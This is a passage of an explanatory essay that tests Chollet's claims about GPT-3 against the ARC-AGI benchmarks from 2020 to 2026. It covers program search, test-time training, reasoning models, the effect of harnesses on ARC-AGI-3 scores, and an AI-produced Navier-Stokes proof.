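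Greenblatt's method solved 50 percent of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks. Readers pointed out that the title was wrong to call this the state of the art, because an earlier entry had scored slightly more on the public set, though only 34 percent on the private one. Greenblatt accepted the correction. ARC Prize later tested a version that wrote 2,048 programs per task. It scored 42 percent on the public evaluation set and 43 percent on the semi-private set, so memorized public answers probably contributed little.

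The score depended on both the number of programs generated and the quality of the prompts. With the simplest prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle, it was 25 percent. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Better prompts and more programs raised the score to 37 percent, and the correction step raised it to 50 percent. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50 percent without corrections would take 100,000 programs per puzzle with the best prompt, or 1.5 million with the simplest. By that estimate, six days of one person's work on prompts and grid descriptions greatly reduced the computing needed.

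### Training on the puzzle itself

The leading teams in ARC Prize 2024 adapted the model differently, by changing its weights for each puzzle, which Chollet and colleagues call test-time training. A team first trains a language model on many ARC-like puzzles. When a new puzzle arrives, the software makes a small training set from the puzzle's solved pairs, for instance by treating two of three pairs as the examples and the third as the question. It then enlarges this set by rotating the grids and swapping their colours. For each puzzle, a fresh copy of the model trains briefly on the enlarged set and predicts the test grid directly.

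The winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5 percent on the private set with an 8-billion-parameter model. They generated answers to several altered versions of each puzzle and preferred the answer that was most stable across them. MindsAI, which had pioneered the technique for ARC, scored 55.5 percent but did not publish its code, so it could not win. Akyürek and colleagues scored 47.5 percent on the semi-private set, also with an 8-billion-parameter model.

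Jack Cole, who leads MindsAI, had earlier reached about 35 percent with a model of 240 million parameters, around 700 times smaller than GPT-3. Chollet told Patel that without test-time training this approach gets 1 or 2 percent. These figures strongly support his view that the models lacked something other than size. But Cole had first trained the model on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, the kind of preparation that Chollet warned about.

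### Did the ability come from the model or the search?

Greenblatt argues that GPT-4o must have been learning from its prompt. Programs written at random would almost never reproduce three ARC examples, so the model must have greatly narrowed the possibilities by reading the puzzle if a few thousand attempts included a correct program. On this view, the base model already had the ability, and the search made up for its poor vision and coding mistakes. Jeremy Berman, who later topped the same leaderboard with 53.6 percent on the semi-private set, wondered in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* whether the leading models might already have the intelligence to solve ARC with enough prodding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model Berman used, had scored 14 percent when ARC Prize asked it directly for the answer.

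Chollet thinks the search supplied what the model lacked. He calls a language model combined with a code interpreter "neurosymbolic", meaning part neural network and part explicit program, and he had recommended this kind of combination in 2020. The history of ARC partly supports him. Brute-force search with no language model solved 20 percent of the private tasks in 2020, or 49 percent counting every task that at least one team solved. A score near 50 percent therefore doesn't require much intelligence from any one component. However, those searches depended on operations that people had designed for ARC, whereas GPT-4o wrote its programs in ordinary Python.

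GPT-4o could propose the right rule for about half the puzzles, which is hard to explain if it could only retrieve familiar tasks. But it often did so too rarely for a single answer to be useful. Under Chollet's own efficiency-based definition of intelligence, needing thousands of attempts at a simple puzzle that a person usually solves in a few guesses is a weak form of the ability rather than its absence. His third claim, that scale would not fix the flaw, holds up fairly well for models that answer directly, but the stronger claim that these models cannot put together anything new does not.

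Test-time training supports Greenblatt's side less, because it changes the model's weights and so does not show what the model could learn from a prompt alone. Chollet describes it as a shallow recombination of the many small programs already stored in the model. If so, the model had the programs but could not combine them without further training.

### The supply of training data

Chollet's fourth claim was that training data was the bottleneck and could not grow another hundredfold. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. The technical report on Qwen3, a family of models that Alibaba released in 2025, gives a figure of about 36 trillion:

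36 trillion ÷ 300 billion = 120

Taken literally, the claim was wrong within five years. But Chollet was talking about text from the web, and Qwen3's training data also includes trillions of tokens of synthetic text, such as textbook passages, exercises and code written by earlier Qwen models. Alibaba has not published the exact share. A hundred times GPT-3's data would be 30 trillion tokens, so if more than 6 trillion of Qwen3's tokens were synthetic, the rest would fall short of that. Even if half were synthetic, the rest would be 60 times GPT-3's data, far more than the incremental growth Chollet expected.

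By 2024 Chollet no longer described data as the obstacle. He told Patel that scaling up a model's memory was "the easy part" and the architecture of intelligence was the hard part. The growth in data supports his third claim, because a shortage of text cannot explain why larger models improved so slowly at ARC.

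## Reasoning models and ARC, 2024 to 2026

Between December 2024 and September 2026, language models that reason before they answer beat all three versions of ARC. The newest version is a set of games without instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished most of their levels in fewer moves than a typical person. These results contradict Chollet's expectation that GPT-3's successors would keep failing at new tasks. They are weaker evidence against his doubts about scale, because developers had also changed how they trained the models and how much computation the models used on each problem.

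### How a reasoning model differs from GPT-3

Given an ARC puzzle, GPT-3 had to start writing the output grid before it had written anything about the rule. A reasoning model also produces text one token at a time, but it writes out its working at length before answering. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often in mathematics or programming, where software can check the answers, and training makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

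In the puzzle of the blue lines and rectangles, a reasoning model can write down the guess "large rectangles turn blue", compare it with the second solved pair, find a large rectangle that kept its colour, and try another rule. Its weights stay fixed, so this is still in-context learning, but the model now adds its own working to the context. It is also a form of test-time adaptation, in which a model uses computation to work on a particular task when someone poses it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists reasoning systems separately from base models, which answer directly, and plots many of them at several levels of effort. Scores typically rise with more reasoning and then level off.

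### o3

OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set in December 2024, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. In a statement that Willison reprinted, Chollet credited o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to change. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53 percent at its medium setting.

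OpenAI had trained the December version of o3 on ARC's public training set. The semi-private puzzles were unpublished, so o3 could not have memorized their answers, but its training had covered the format and many of the underlying concepts. Under Chollet's definition, such training lowers the test's generalization difficulty. It also does not meet his June 2024 condition that training should not try to anticipate the test.

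Chollet attributed the jump to search at test time, not scale. The figures only partly support him. Using 172 times as much computation, or about seven and a half doublings, added roughly 1.6 points per doubling. Greenblatt's search had already taken GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, about halfway to o3's best score. Much of the rest probably came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to use its computation at test time more effectively.

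### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize announced a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and AI systems scored close to zero on it. Google's Gemini 3 reached 31.1 percent in November. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, reached 84.6 percent in February 2026.

Contest entries had to use far less computation. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 percent at 20 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the "refinement loop" as that year's main development. In such a loop, a system proposes a solution to one puzzle, revises it using feedback, and repeats. Greenblatt's correction step in 2024 was an early example.

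A year later four teams passed 85 percent on the private puzzles. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. ARC Prize lists the computing budget for contest entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 can therefore no longer be dismissed as the product of enormous expense, as o3's best score could be in 2024.

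A better objection is still that the models had practised on ARC-style puzzles. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that a model used ARC's standard colour for each digit although the prompt contained only digits, which strongly suggests that its training data included ARC puzzles. Chollet wrote in February 2026 that the big laboratories had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2. This practice did not give the models the answers to the hidden puzzles, but it made those puzzles more familiar than Chollet intended.

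### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaces puzzles with games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it which shapes are objects, what the actions do or how to win. Its score depends on how many actions it takes on each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. To score 100 percent, it has to finish every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

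This score comes closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the grid puzzles did, because actions are the experience a player needs to acquire the skill. The score still leaves out everything the model learned in training.

The best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays by two newer models that also scored below 1 percent. It found that a model could be right about the effect of a single action and still be wrong about how the game worked.

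Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes the model its observations and determines what it remembers. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

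The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter compresses the earlier material instead of deleting it. The two setups produce very different scores for every model that has a score on both.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | no score |
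| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no score |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score |

Astra's results in September 2026 were a large advance by either measure. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent although the models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW also argues that the 99.9 percent belongs to an assembled system, not to the model on sale.

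That last point matters to a buyer, but it does little to weaken the claim that Astra learned the games. The adapter contains no information about their rules, and it lets the model remember what it has already worked out, as any human player does. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and it also tests whether a model writes down the right things, but the adapter seems to be the better test of whether a model can learn.

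ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also shows that the amount of reasoning mattered little once Astra could remember. It scored 96.7 percent through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7 percent in the standard harness at maximum effort, which also cost more to run.

ARC Prize had set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In an adapter run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels and averaged about half as many. This disproved the organisation's expectation that AI would need more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

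People were still much cheaper than Astra, although Chollet's formula does not include monetary cost. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the full test would have about a hundred games. At those rates, people could play all of them for less than $1,800, while Astra's best run cost $18,817.

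### Scale or adaptation?

Results from some very small systems support Chollet's view that size was not what GPT-3 lacked. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles for an hour and a half. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation set, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4o when asked directly. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, about 2,300 times smaller than GPT-3, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using a program search with no neural network.

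Vakde also points out that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles appears in the training puzzles. A solver therefore has to combine familiar concepts in new ways, which involves less novelty than Chollet's "extreme generalization".

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public ARC-AGI-3 games show how much a model can improve without changes to its weights. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use the program to plan.

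| How GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Standard harness | 13.3% |
| Private reasoning kept, long history summarized | 38.3% |
| Rules written and tested as a program | 95.35% |

The last score is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran the games that went badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. This is still probably the best evidence for the explicit programs Chollet recommended in 2020. It is also evidence against his low opinion of the model, since Sol wrote the programs itself.

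Critics of Chollet reply that reasoning models are still GPT-type models, and they can make a good argument from the scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent in the standard harness, and about four months later Astra scored 62.7 percent in the same harness. Both models could reason at length, so test-time reasoning cannot explain the difference, and OpenAI must have changed something in the model. The change could have been greater scale, better reinforcement learning or practice on similar games, but outsiders can't tell which.

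Astra's notes complicate the dispute further. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. Other notes tracked the positions of controls, the direction the player was facing and the current turn. ARC Prize describes the result as a compact symbolic model of the game, though not a full programming language.

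In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), who has argued for almost a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating". Chollet could make a similar claim for his own proposal. But in 2020 he expected engineers to write the symbolic part and place it around the neural network, whereas Astra produced its notation by generating text, the same basic operation that GPT-3 performed. Chollet was right that explicit structure would help, but apparently wrong that engineers had to supply it. Marcus adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

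Chollet's emphasis on test-time search is also newer than his criticism of GPT-3. He deserves credit for calling for a search over new programs in June 2024, before o3 existed. But in his 2020 remarks on GPT-3, he did not anticipate that a language model could learn to do much of the searching itself.

### The charge of moving the target

Each time AI systems mastered one version of ARC, they faced a harder one. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a model scored above 85 percent. ARC-AGI-2 lasted eleven months before Deep Think came within half a point of that mark, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months if the adapter counts. Critics see Chollet as a sceptic who keeps moving the target.

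The dates weaken the charge. ARC Prize previewed ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, while ARC-AGI-2 was still largely unsolved, so the games were not a rushed response to AI solving it. ARC Prize also says openly that it builds each version around tasks that people can do and AI still cannot. It warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and repeated the warning after Astra's result.

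The critics have a better case about how people use the tests. A gap found by searching for models' remaining weaknesses is not independent evidence for a claim made about GPT-3 in 2020. The claim cannot be refuted if every failure on a new version counts for Chollet and no success on an old one counts against him. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 might matter little once models had better memory, and something close to that happened two months later.

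Chollet has changed his forecasts in response. A Hacker News thread (intenex et al.) quotes his February 2026 prediction that ARC-AGI-3 would last "about one year", or less if laboratories targeted it. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence earlier. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones.

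### New programs and new proofs

Chollet's fifth claim was that GPT-3 could not solve unseen programming problems. Astra solved several such problems while playing ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that let it run code. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols' movements. A fourth program checked Astra's predictions against what happened in the game.

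Retrieval explains part of this. Astra's training data surely included many textbook methods for searching a maze, but not the behavior of the guards in this particular game. Astra had to infer that behavior from play and express it in code that ran. By Chollet's own argument, a blend of familiar programs would rarely run.

OpenAI cites a run in which Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. The task may not have been new to Sol, though, because the model could draw on whatever the web contained about the original game.

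Success on open mathematical problems is harder to attribute to memorization, because no solution exists for a model to have memorized. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer has checked it.

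The agents could certainly have retrieved known theorems and techniques, and they may have had more help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, the central idea was partly human, but the agents still had to turn it into a complete argument that nobody had published.

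A proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, however convincing it looks, so passing it takes more than the plausibility Chollet complained of in 2020. The success is therefore partly due to a combination he would recognize, in which a neural network proposes steps and an explicit program enforces the rules. The reasoning was also inefficient, taking up to 880,000 agent-hours. But the result counts against his claim that GPT-3's successors would fail on truly new problems, because they solved one that mathematicians had not.
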